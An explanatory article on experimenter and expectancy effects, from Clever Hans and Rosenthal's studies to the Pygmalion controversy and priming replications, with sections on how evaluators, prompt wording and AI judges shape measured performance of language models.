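# Experimenter Effects in Tests of People and AI Systems: How the Evaluator's Identity, Expectations and Feedback Change Measured Performance

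## What a test score owes to the person running the test

An experimenter effect is any change in a study's result caused by the person running the study. Psychologists have looked for such effects in examiners, teachers and laboratory assistants for about a century. More recently, researchers have begun asking whether similar effects occur when the test-taker is an AI system. The standard example, a case involving a horse, is much older than either line of research.

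Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who showed him daily, free of charge, in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He spelled words using a numbered table, gave the weekday for a date, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Many people suspected fraud, but Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then set up a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

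### What Pfungst varied

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes a basic test in which a questioner showed the horse a card with a number on it and asked him to tap the number. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the number and 8% of the 49 where nobody present knew it. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that tiredness could not explain the failures. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 problems right. When the men repeated the same problems knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

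The card trials show that Hans's score depended on what the questioner knew, but they don't show why. The questioner may have given the answer away without meaning to. Hans's admirers argued instead that he could do arithmetic, but that when he could tell a questioner didn't know the answer, he lost respect for him and started playing the fool. The trials can't rule this out, because Hans would do worse with an ignorant questioner under either explanation.

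Pfungst next varied what the horse could see. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand first out of sight, then in view. Hans got 89% of answers right when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was hidden. Pfungst counted 11 of the 102 trials separately because he couldn't be sure whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so the difference came from what he could see rather than from discomfort.

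Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found out what Hans was responding to. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. In later laboratory tests, Pfungst played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two of them made the same kind of movement, seldom by as much as a millimetre. Because the cue was the movement of the head, a questioner could turn his back and still get the right answer, although retellings often say that Hans read faces.

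Pfungst could now get wrong answers on purpose, which rules out the sulking theory. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and got 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 and got 14. Hans would also start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note, even though Pfungst had asked nothing. A horse that could add and was only sulking would have no reason to do any of this.

### Capability and measured performance

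Capability is what a person or AI system can do on a task under conditions that draw out its best work. Measured performance is the score that one evaluator (anyone who runs a test) obtains on one occasion, under one set of conditions. Hans's measured performance at reading numbers was 98%, but as far as Pfungst could find, he had no capability to read them. He did have a remarkable capability for spotting tiny movements, which the test was not intended to measure.

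An evaluator can make a score higher or lower than the test-taker's ability warrants. Leaking the answers raises the score, and discouraging effort lowers it. An examiner who sighs, hurries or suggests that the test is pointless may get less out of a child than the child can do. The two problems need different remedies. Keeping the answers from the evaluator prevents leaks, but a discouraged child will do just as badly for an examiner who doesn't know them. To address discouragement, someone has to look for conditions under which the child does better.

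Even cueing by the experimenter, which people have understood since Pfungst, is still a problem. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) describes reviewing a manuscript in which the experimenter laid out the choices, watched the animal choose, and then wrote down the result. Beran complained that too many such papers pass peer review without proper controls for cueing.

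### Three routes of influence

Hans's questioners changed what the horse did. An evaluator can also leave behaviour unchanged but record it wrongly, or record it correctly but misinterpret it. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, call effects on behaviour "interactional" and group errors of observation and interpretation as "noninteractional". Rosenthal (1993), in *Interpersonal expectations*, makes the same distinction to separate experiments in which an investigator's expectations changed how people and rats behaved from older work on biased observers.

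All three happened in von Osten's courtyard. The misrecording came from an earlier set of blinders that were too small. In 39 of 108 trials with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as ones in which the horse could not see the questioner. Combined with the 25 trials in which Hans really couldn't, they raise his score "without seeing" from 24% to about 53%, which largely hides his dependence on sight.

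Misrecording needs no participant who can respond to the observer. Early in the twentieth century the French physicist Blondlot announced a new radiation, N rays, whose effects observers could supposedly see with the naked eye. As Rosnow and Rosenthal retell the story, Blondlot gave a demonstration in a darkened room while an assistant called out intensity readings as an aluminium prism turned. When the lights came up, the physicist R. W. Wood was sitting in the front row holding the prism. (N rays from the human brain were also among the explanations people offered for Hans.)

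Hans's admirers observed his behavior accurately but misinterpreted it. They attributed his wrong answers to stubbornness. When he tapped faster for large numbers, they thought he was impatient with the long count. In fact, he tapped faster the further a questioner leaned forward, and von Osten leaned further for large numbers. Sometimes Hans began one tap too many and drew his hoof back, which looked like a change of mind but was a response to a late jerk of the questioner's head.

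The remedy depends on how the evaluator affected the score. If the evaluator misinterpreted the data, anyone with access to the data can dispute the interpretation. If the evaluator observed the behaviour incorrectly, somebody has to observe it again or check the observation against a recording. If the evaluator changed the behaviour itself, even a perfect count of Hans's taps would still show 98% correct answers, and the only remedy is to change the evaluator or what the evaluator knows.

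### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text someone gives it is called the prompt. A system prompt is text that a developer or company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set the model's role and rules. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In tests of language models, the evaluator may be the person who writes the prompts, the person who grades the answers or, quite often now, a second language model that grades them.

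Measured performance differs from capability in AI systems too. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Melanie Mitchell argues that benchmark scores rarely predict what a model can do in real use, and cites Pfungst's controls as an example of the work AI testing neglects. "Rarely" may be too strong, but an experiment by Mitchell's group supports the concern. They gave three reasoning models puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown. This is not an experimenter effect, because any shortcut was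 in the puzzles and would have been there whoever ran the test.

### A score as a sum

To keep these influences apart, it helps to write a score as a sum:

score = capability + evaluator + evaluator-by-participant + wording + noise

Suppose Priya's capability is 70 and Tom's is 60 on a test marked out of 100. The evaluator term is the effect an examiner has on everybody's score. Adler is encouraging and adds 4 points, while Boyd is brisk and takes off 4. The evaluator-by-participant term is the further effect specific to a pairing of examiner and participant. Tom warms to Adler and gains a further 3 points with him, but Boyd makes him nervous and he loses a further 3. For Priya, it is the other way round.

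| | Capability | Tested by Adler | Tested by Boyd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya | 70 | 70 + 4 − 3 = 71 | 70 − 4 + 3 = 69 |
| Tom | 60 | 60 + 4 + 3 = 67 | 60 − 4 − 3 = 53 |

The real gap between the two test-takers is 10 points, but Adler measures 4 and Boyd measures 16. The pairing term causes these errors because it remains when one score is subtracted from the other. Adler's general kindness raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the gap.

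The wording term is the effect of how the questions are phrased. For example, a clumsy double negative might lower the score by 2 points. Noise is the variation that remains when the same person retakes the same test with the same wording and examiner, such as a lucky guess that adds 1 point. Together, these two effects change Priya's 71 from Adler to 70.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) fits a sum of this sort to about 350,000 grades that language models acting as judges gave to the answers of other AI systems. Anand's version has terms for the system, the question, the judge and their combinations. Asking more questions shrinks the terms that involve questions, but only adding judges shrinks the system-by-judge term. Reliability is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. If the real differences have a variance of 3 and the system-by-judge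 term has a variance of 1, the reliability of a test with one judge cannot exceed 3/(3+1), or 0.75, however many questions it has.

On a benchmark called MT-Bench, scored by its own rules, two judges reached a reliability of 0.75 with 30 questions, while one judge reached it with 77. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions. The size of the problem depends a lot on procedure. When Anand had the judges pick the better of two answers instead of giving marks, the system-by-judge term almost vanished, but a different bias appeared, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

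The evaluator term alone can also account for much of the variance. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, practitioners rated the quality of the test items, and differences in rater severity accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in their ratings. Severity affected only the recorded ratings, because raters could not change the items.

In principle, noise is easy to measure by giving a model the same prompt many times. Anand nearly failed to measure it because the service that passed requests to the judges was storing and reusing their replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeat gradings were exact copies of earlier ones, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

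Hans's results can be only partly sorted into the same terms. Pfungst's success in getting the horse to tap 7 rose from 53% in the first half of his trials to 96% in the second, while von Osten's results held steady at around 90%. Pfungst attributed the improvement to his own practice and none of it to the horse. He may have become a better signaller in general or only with this horse, and with a single participant nobody can separate the evaluator term from the pairing term. One of the two people whose heads Pfungst never saw move in the laboratory had also tried repeatedly with Hans and failed, which hints at an evaluator effect because neither Pfungst nor the horse could read his signals. When Pfungst stood further back than usual, Hans shuffled backward until he had his accustomed view of him, which hints at a pairing effect.

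In the table, averaging over the two examiners gives back 70 and 60 because the example makes their effects cancel, but real evaluators may all bias scores in the same direction. Rosnow and Rosenthal compare this to a grocer weighing grapes with a thumb on the scale. Repeated weighings cancel out small slips but not the pressure of the thumb. If every available examiner is slightly discouraging, the average over examiners is a good estimate of how people perform when slightly discouraged, which understates their capability.

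### Is it the person or the words?

Hans could observe his questioners' heads, voices and usual positions, but a language model mostly encounters an evaluator through text. The evaluator's identity therefore reaches the model as wording. If adding "I am a professor of chemistry" to a prompt raises the score, the model may be responding to the evaluator being a professor, to the word "chemistry", or to the prompt being one sentence longer.

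How much a prompt's wording matters seems to depend on the task and on what is varied. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three families of prompting strategy, including one that has the model reason step by step, and found that the choice among them explained little of the variance compared with other sources. That is mildly reassuring about those strategies, but it is little evidence of how a sentence introducing the asker affects scores.

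A tester can separate the effect of the asker's identity from the effect of wording by phrasing each asker's description in several ways. Suppose three phrasings for a professor give scores of 74, 70 and 72, and three for a school pupil give 73, 69 and 71. The averages are 72 and 71, but a tester who had tried only the first professor phrasing and the second pupil phrasing would have reported a five-point effect of status. A difference between askers needs to be large compared with the spread among phrasings for the same asker before a tester calls it social. It also helps to include a sentence of similar length that mentions chemistry but no person.

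The phrasings have to be versions of the same test, though. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, answer format and scoring constant, and under that condition the effect of wording shrinks as one averages over more variants. Changing who is asking can break this condition unnoticed. If the prompt says that the person asking is nine years old, a simpler explanation is a better answer, but a grader using a fixed marking scheme may well take points off for it. The score then falls even though the model's capability hasn't changed and the model arguably did the right thing. On a multiple-choice question, the correct letter is the same for a child and a professor, so a drop in score is harder to attribute to the model suitably adapting its answer to the asker.

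## When the experimenter expects a result

An expectancy effect is an experimenter effect in which the evaluator's prediction helps to bring about the predicted result. In *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, Rosenthal and Rubin (1978) require that the experimenter shaped the response, typically by treating people or animals differently without noticing, rather than just predicting it correctly. The sociologist Robert Merton had described the general pattern using the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail. Clever Hans's questioners also fit the definition, but Pfungst was trying to explain one horse's behavior. Until the late 1950s, nobody had deliberately given experimenters different expectations to see whether their results would differ.

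### A dissertation that started unevenly

Robert Rosenthal came to the problem by accident in the mid-1950s, when he was a graduate student at UCLA studying projection, the tendency to see one's own states in other people. His 108 subjects, who were college students and hospital patients with paranoid symptoms, rated how successful or unsuccessful people in photographs seemed. Some subjects then succeeded and others failed at what looked like an intelligence test, while a neutral group took no test. Everyone then rated a second set of photographs. Rosenthal predicted that people who had just succeeded would see more success in others than before, and he measured this by the change in their ratings.

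Rosenthal also ran an analysis he didn't need, comparing the ratings each group had made before the treatment. The people about to succeed averaged −1.52, significantly lower than those about to fail (−1.02) and the neutral group (−0.86). This was a problem because a lower start makes a large gain more likely. Even if all three groups had finished at the same level, the success group would have improved the most, and Rosenthal would have counted that as support for his hypothesis.

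The success and failure groups had heard identical instructions up to that point, but Rosenthal knew which treatment each person would get. He suspected that his tone or manner had differed between the groups. One experimenter and one unplanned comparison can't establish that, since groups sometimes start out unequal by chance. Some faculty members told him that they lost a few dissertations this way now and then. He decided to try to produce the effect deliberately with several experimenters, partly, he admits, to show that he wasn't the only one.

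### Photographs and rats

The best-known of these experiments, which Rosenthal published with Kermit Fode in 1963, again used photographs. According to *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* (Holtz, 2021), student experimenters received 20 photographs of faces that earlier raters had judged neutral on average, on a scale from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Rosenthal and Fode told the students that they were replicating a well-established finding, as students do in physics labs. They told half the students to expect an average rating of +5 and the other half to expect −5.

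*The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect* (Chow, 1994), a critique of the study, reports that the students expecting success obtained an average of +4.05 and those expecting failure −0.95. This 5-point gap is half the gap between the two expectations. Most of the shortfall came from the students expecting failure, whose average was barely below neutral, while those expecting success came within a point of their target.

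There is no correct answer to whether a stranger with a blank expression has recently succeeded, so this experiment measured responses rather than ability. The rat experiments come closer to measuring ability, because a rat either learns the maze or doesn't. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe the first one, in which a dozen students trained rats to run a maze using visual cues. The researchers assigned the rats at random, but told half the students that their rats came from a "maze-bright" strain and the other half that theirs were "maze-dull". The supposedly bright rats learned significantly better. A second experiment, at Ohio State University, had the same outcome with a series of learning tasks in a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal works for rewards. Rosnow and Rosenthal add that neither study showed any sign of students falsifying results, though an automatic record would have been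 more reassuring.

In the photograph studies, every experimenter read out the same instructions, so they must have conveyed their expectations through how they read or how they looked. Putting a screen between experimenter and participant halved the effect. John Adair and J. S. Epstein then recorded experimenters who expected high or low ratings and played the recordings to new participants. The recordings produced as large an effect as the experimenters had in person. In another study, where people judged the lengths of tones, E. J. Zoble and R. S. Lehman found that either sound or sight alone could convey the expectation. Rosnow and Rosenthal suggest that people who can only hear or only see the experimenter pay closer attention to that one channel.

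An experimenter's own opinion of the photographs seems to affect participants' ratings less than the result the experimenter expects. In ten experiments with 161 student experimenters and 900 participants, the experimenters first rated the photographs themselves. Their average ratings correlated at only about 0.15 with those of their participants.

### Adding up 345 studies

By the late 1970s, researchers had run hundreds of such experiments. Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin pooled the results of 345 of them in a meta-analysis. They sorted the studies into eight areas and estimated an effect size, d, for each area. d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If expectations had no effect, about 5% of the studies should have reached significance by chance.

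| Research area | Share of studies significant in the predicted direction | Average d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory interviews | 38% | 0.14 |
| Reaction time | 22% | 0.17 |
| Learning and ability | 29% | 0.54 |
| Person perception (such as rating photographs) | 27% | 0.55 |
| Inkblot tests | 44% | 0.84 |
| Everyday situations | 40% | 0.88 |
| Psychophysical judgments (such as comparing tones) | 43% | 1.05 |
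| Animal learning | 73% | 1.73 |

The median d across the areas was 0.70, but that number is a poor guide to any particular test because the largest average in the table is twelve times the smallest. The two columns are also only loosely related. Studies of laboratory interviews reached significance fairly often despite a tiny average effect, which can happen because significance depends on a study's size as well as its effect size.

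The obvious worry is that researchers published their successes and left their failures in a drawer. Rosenthal and Rubin therefore worked out how many unseen studies with null results it would take to drag the combined result back to the edge of significance. They needed more than 65,000. The usual way to do this calculation is to give each study a z score, its result divided by its standard error, so that 0 means no effect and 1.645 is just significant in the predicted direction. Adding N hidden studies that average zero leaves the total of the z scores unchanged but increases the number it is divided by:

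combined z = (sum of the z scores) / √(345 + N)

The combined z falls to 1.645 only when N reaches 65,000, so the z scores must sum to about 420, or an average of about 1.2 per study. The average study was therefore not significant on its own. The 65,000 figure is so large because several hundred modest results were mostly in the same direction.

The method assumes that the hidden studies average exactly zero, which overstates how many are needed. If expectations had no effect and researchers hid everything except the significant successes, the hidden studies would average slightly below zero, at a z of about −0.11, and about 3,000 of them would be enough. That is still an implausible number for a field with 345 known studies, so hidden studies are a poor explanation for the whole effect.

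Selective publication may well explain part of the size of the reported expectancy effect. Doctoral dissertations are easier to trace than other unpublished work, and their authors have less opportunity to suppress a null result. Rosnow and Rosenthal report a median d of 0.38 for dissertations and 0.82 for all other studies. Dissertations may differ in other ways, but a d near 0.4 is probably a better starting estimate of the typical effect in this literature than one near 0.7.

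Recent papers cite a later pooled figure of d = 0.63 across 464 studies. Schlitz, Delorme and colleagues (2021), in *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task*, trace it to a 1994 article by Rosenthal. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of this size would be about 9 points. The figure is not an independent check on the 1978 summary because it comes from the same growing collection of studies.

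### What the critics said

T. X. Barber and colleagues soon tried several times to reproduce the photograph experiment and failed, and Holtz lists two further failures from 1968. One of these, Jacob's *The experimenter bias effect* (1968), added a group of experimenters who had no expectation. Jacob found no bias in the ratings, but the raters' guesses about what their experimenter expected differed between the groups. The raters apparently picked up on the expectation without it affecting their ratings.

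Rosenthal replied that a significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other, and that the failed replications, taken together, still pointed to an effect. Holtz notes that this effect was probably smaller than in the original studies. In the 1978 table, the person-perception studies had an average d of 0.55, but nearly three quarters of them were not significant, which is consistent with Rosenthal's reply. Small studies will often fail to detect an effect of that size, because a study needs about 50 independent observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

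Barber also attacked the way Rosenthal analysed data. In the title of a 1969 article, he objected to "post-mortem analyses", comparisons that a researcher chooses after seeing the results. Rosenthal and Rubin's summary partly addresses this objection, because it counts how often the predicted result was significant. The median across areas was 39%, where chance would give 5%. But if researchers in the individual studies had tried several comparisons and reported the best, more than 5% would have come out significant by chance.

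The students might also have cheated or made recording errors in the direction they expected. Rosenthal and Rubin looked separately at studies with specific controls for these problems and found a median d of 0.48. Chow argues that students could also have influenced the ratings on purpose, which such controls wouldn't prevent. Rosenthal and Fode had promised their students $2 an hour instead of $1 if the results came out "properly", and a student might also have taken the expected figure as a measure of competence. Adair and Epstein's recordings can't rule out deliberate influence, since a voice can carry an intentional hint as easily as an accidental one. This matters for the claim that the influence is unconscious, but much less for whether the score is trustworthy.

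Others objected that it makes little sense to average results from studies of rats, inkblots and reaction times. Rosenthal and Rubin responded by testing and estimating the effect in each area as well as overall, and Harris and Rosenthal conclude in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research* that the evidence was firm in all eight areas. Separate estimates are a good way to check whether such effects occur in more than one kind of study, but the overall average still has no clear meaning because it depends on how many studies of each kind people happened to run.

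Chow's main objection is about design, and I think it is the most useful of the lot.

 

An experiment compares at least two conditions, but Rosenthal and Fode's students each collected ratings under only one, so the study doesn't show whether an experimenter's expectations can change the difference between conditions. An influence that raises every rating equally does not change that difference, just as Adler's general kindness did not change the gap between Priya and Tom. Chow quotes Rosenthal as also saying that effects on averages need not be effects on differences. The study of bright and dull rats has the same weakness, since each student believed they were training only one kind of rat.

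Chow then ran a version in which each student had two conditions to compare. Twenty students, each told that the average rating should be +5, 0 or −5, showed 146 raters a mixture of smiling and sad faces. Smiling faces scored 3.32 on average and sad ones −0.53. The difference between them was 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 in the three groups, which was not a significant variation. The expected average also had no significant effect on the ratings overall.

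The second result is a clear failure to find an expectancy effect. The first is less informative, because Chow had given the students an expectation about the average, not about the difference between smiling and sad faces. The faces were also much less ambiguous than Rosenthal and Fode's, and the students tested people in groups with an overhead projector, which may have given them less chance to influence the responses. Chow rejects the appeal to ambiguity because the theory is supposed to cover all experiments. This objection counts against the strongest version of the theory, but a real effect can still depend on the task.

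By then most psychologists had stopped paying attention to experimenter effects. Klein and colleagues (2012) searched a leading social psychology journal for terms such as "experimenter bias" and found that use of these terms peaked in the 1970s and then fell. They also read the methods of 346 experiments in two journals. Most of the laboratory studies didn't give enough information to tell whether an experimenter was in the room.

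### Two clocks in a corridor

An experiment on walking revived interest. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. This is an example of priming, in which exposure to an idea influences what someone does next. An assistant who didn't know which students had seen the words timed them with a stopwatch. The report mentioned no similar precaution for the experimenter who handed out the task, and Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, found that a glance at the sheet was enough to reveal which condition a student was in.

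For their first experiment, Doyen and colleagues hid infrared sensors 9.75 metres apart in a corridor and tested 120 students. Four experimenters followed a strict script, and the task came in a sealed envelope so they couldn't see which version each student got. Primed students took 6.27 seconds to walk the distance and unprimed students took 6.39, which was not a significant difference.

The second experiment had 50 new participants and ten experimenters, each of whom tested five people. Doyen and colleagues spent an hour persuading half the experimenters that primed people would walk slower and the other half that they would walk faster. To strengthen these beliefs, each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters knew who had received the prime. They used stopwatches because the researchers had told them the infrared equipment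 was unreliable.

| What experimenters expected of primed people | Clock | Primed (seconds) | Unprimed (seconds) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 | 6.52 | +0.43 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 | +0.52 |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 | 6.01 | +0.06 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 | −0.63 |

The experimenters' expectations could not bias the infrared sensors, so the infrared times show how people actually walked, and any discrepancy in the stopwatch times is recording error. When experimenters expected slowing, primed people took 0.43 seconds longer, and the stopwatches exaggerated this by only 0.09 seconds. When experimenters expected speeding, walking times barely changed, but the stopwatches recorded a difference of −0.63 seconds instead of +0.06. With stopwatches alone, Doyen and colleagues would have concluded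 that experimenters' expectations can make people walk either faster or slower.

On average, experimenters who expected primed people to be fast recorded them as 0.27 seconds faster than they were, and unprimed people as 0.42 seconds slower. The researchers attributed these stopwatch errors to experimenters bracing themselves for a fast event and stopping the watch badly, but general haste would not push the two groups' times in opposite directions. The averages suggest that the errors depended on which group the experimenters expected to be fast.

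This design also answers Chow's objection, because every experimenter tested people from both conditions. Doyen and colleagues checked whether results clustered by experimenter, using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that lies between experimenters rather than among the participants each one tested. The correlation was very low and not significantly different from zero, so they treated all 50 participants as independent. With only ten experimenters and five participants each, however, such a check would miss a true correlation of 0.1 about three times in four. If the correlation were that large, the 50 participants would provide only as much information as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.1), or about 36, independent ones.

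The small number of experimenters matters most when comparing the two belief groups, because each experimenter held only one belief and each group had only five experimenters. By the infrared clock, people took 6.75 seconds on average with experimenters who expected slowing and 6.04 seconds with those who expected speeding. That gap is larger than the priming effect, and it also appears among unprimed people. An hour of talk about slow walking may have made the first group of experimenters more leisurely with everyone, or those five may have been more leisurely to begin with.

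The contrast between the two experiments is also weaker than it looks. Walking times varied much more in the first experiment, with standard deviations of 1.11 and 2.15 seconds, compared with 0.31 to 0.57 in the second. Those figures give the first experiment's difference a margin of error of roughly 0.6 seconds either way, before any adjustment for how fast people walked on the way in, so a real slowing of 0.43 seconds could have gone undetected. Rosenthal's reply to Barber applies here as well, since one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the blinding made the difference.

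### Telling the experimenter the wrong condition

Doyen and colleagues think the slowing required both the prime and the experimenter's expectation, because primed people did not speed up for experimenters who expected them to. They may be right, but it may just be easier to slow someone down than to speed them up. Everyone the experimenters believed to be primed had in fact been primed, so the experimenters alone could have caused the slowing.

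To test whether belief alone has an effect, Gilder and Heerey misled experimenters about which prime each participant had received (*The Role of Experimenter Belief in Social Priming*, 2018). Their earlier double-blind experiment had failed to show the expected effect of a social prime on thinking tasks. Across four experiments, participants' behaviour varied with the prime the experimenter believed they had received, not the one they had actually received. Participants also perceived their experimenters differently depending on that belief, which suggests that the experimenters had behaved differently towards them. This is stronger evidence than the walking study for an effect of belief alone, and cognitive tasks are closer to what an ability test measures.

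A later test by Schlitz, Delorme and colleagues found little effect. They recruited 32 experimenters, each responsible for 12 participants, for a computer task meant to detect precognition. Participants judged pictures as pleasant or unpleasant, and the computer flashed a matching or clashing word only after they had answered. The researchers predicted that people would respond faster when the later word was going to match, but they responded slightly slower. The researchers also measured how favourably each experimenter regarded psychic phenomena, using a word-sorting test designed to pick up unconscious associations. A few analyses linked those scores to response times, but the links depended on which slow responses the researchers excluded.

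The experimenters' expectations had very little chance to affect the results of this experiment. The experimenters mostly sent people a web link, so participants were exposed to little of their voice or manner, and a computer recorded the responses, which ruled out errors from misreading a stopwatch. The researchers also measured beliefs that experimenters already held instead of assigning them, so even a clear correlation could have reflected some other difference between believers and sceptics, such as which friends and relatives they recruited.

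## Trainers' expectations, encouragement and feedback

A teacher or drill sergeant has weeks with a trainee, compared with an examiner's perhaps one hour, so their expectations can change what the trainee learns. Suppose a shooting instructor wrongly believes that one recruit is gifted and gives him an extra hour on the range every week. If the recruit then shoots better for any examiner, his capability has risen. If the instructor only shouts encouragement during the final test, the recruit may score higher by trying harder, without being more skilled. An instructor who also marks the test may give the recruit he favours the benefit of the doubt.

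All of these raise the score. To tell them apart, an experiment needs an examiner who doesn't know which recruits the instructor favoured, and a second test after the instructor has left. Few experiments on trainers' expectations have had both.

### The Oak School experiment

After his rat studies, Rosenthal speculated in an article that children, too, might become brighter if their teachers expected them to. Lenore Jacobson, the principal of Spruce School in South San Francisco, wrote to offer her help if he ever did research in classrooms (*Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect*, 2015).

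*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment at Jacobson's school, which the book calls Oak School. In May 1964 the pupils took an ordinary group intelligence test under the name "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition", which supposedly identified children about to spurt ahead intellectually. That autumn each of the 18 teachers received a list of one to nine "spurters". The researchers had picked these children, about a fifth of the school's pupils, at random. A year after the first test, they compared the spurters' gains in IQ with those of the other children.

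| Grade | Other pupils: average gain (number) | "Spurters": average gain (number) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.0 (48) | 27.4 (7) | +15.4 |
| 2 | 7.0 (47) | 16.5 (12) | +9.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 (40) | 5.0 (14) | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 (49) | 5.6 (12) | +3.4 |
| 5 | 17.5 (26) | 17.4 (9) | −0.1 |
| 6 | 10.7 (45) | 10.0 (11) | −0.7 |
| All | 8.4 (255) | 12.2 (65) | +3.8 |

The 19 children labeled spurters in the first two grades account for nearly nine tenths of the school's overall difference. The advantage was about 7 points in the reasoning half of the test and only 2 in the verbal half, and chance could easily explain the 2-point difference. In reasoning, girls labeled spurters gained 17.9 points more than other girls, while boys labeled spurters gained 3.9 points less than other boys.

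Rosenthal then repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two Midwestern schools, and the pattern for boys and girls reversed. In reasoning, boys on the list gained over 16 points and other boys less than 9, while girls on the list gained about 5 and other girls 15. Neither boys nor girls on the list had an advantage in total IQ. Rosenthal and Jacobson calculated that chance would almost never produce such a reversal, and they had no explanation for it. But their calculation assumes fairly regular scores, and the scores at Oak School were very erratic.

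### What was wrong with the scores

The psychologist Richard Snow obtained the original data and reported in *Unfinished Pygmalion* (1969) that the first-graders' average reasoning IQ at the start was 58, which would put a typical child in the range of serious intellectual disability. The test had no norms below 60 or above 160. One child's successive reasoning IQ scores were 17, 148, 110 and 112, and another's were 18, 44, 122 and 98.

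Rosenthal and Jacobson's own figures support this. In the first two grades, children whose teachers had been told nothing about them gained 27 points in reasoning in a year. Most of that gain must have occurred because their starting scores were misleadingly low. On the first test, they may not have understood what to do with a pencil and a page of pictures, or may not have tried.

Rosenthal's side has a fair point that a poor test doesn't automatically favour one group. The researchers had picked the spurters at random, so absurd scores should have turned up about equally often on and off the list. But first grade had only seven spurters, and a few wild scores can outweigh all the others in so small a group. Both of the children just mentioned were on the list, and without them the spurters' advantage in reasoning falls from 7.1 points to about 4.7. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering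 Pygmalion Controversy*, a chapter by the psychologist Lee Jussim, describes Snow's later critiques, which showed that the whole effect depended on such outliers and on scores outside the test's range. Dropping scores after seeing the results is also a problem, and here it removes mainly the youngest children, for whom Rosenthal and Jacobson had claimed an effect. The data can't settle the dispute either way.

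Snow had two further objections that bear on whether the children's capability changed. The teachers gave the tests themselves, so they could have coached or encouraged the listed children. And when the researchers later asked about the lists, the teachers couldn't remember the names and said they had hardly glanced at the lists. An expectation that a teacher had forgotten seems unlikely to have changed a year of teaching.

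### Eighteen experiments on IQ

*Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) pooled 18 experiments of this kind, including the one at Oak School. The average d was 0.11, or less than two IQ points. The effects in individual studies ranged from −0.13 to 0.55.

Raudenbush suspected that many of these experiments had failed because the teachers never believed the false information. In one study, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had not expected the named children to improve, and some explained that they already knew the children. So he sorted the studies by how long the teachers had known their pupils before they heard the prediction.

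| Weeks of prior contact | Studies | Average d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

The trend is steep, but the evidence for it is a little weaker than it looks, because Raudenbush got the idea partly from studies that he then used to test it. Also, researchers who reached teachers early tended to deceive them more thoroughly. One of them falsified past grades and teacher ratings as well as IQ scores, and in another study the principal met each teacher to stress the importance of the false results.

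In the pooled studies where teachers had known the children for two weeks or less, the average effect was 0.34 when the tester knew which children the researchers had named and 0.21 when the tester didn't. These two sets of studies differed in other ways too, and Raudenbush found no reliable effect of the tester's knowledge overall. But Pellegrini and Hicks varied the tester's knowledge within a single experiment in 1972. They found a d of 0.85 with informed testers and 0.19 with uninformed ones, or gains of about 13 and 3 IQ points. Most of the gain in that experiment apparently came from the tester.

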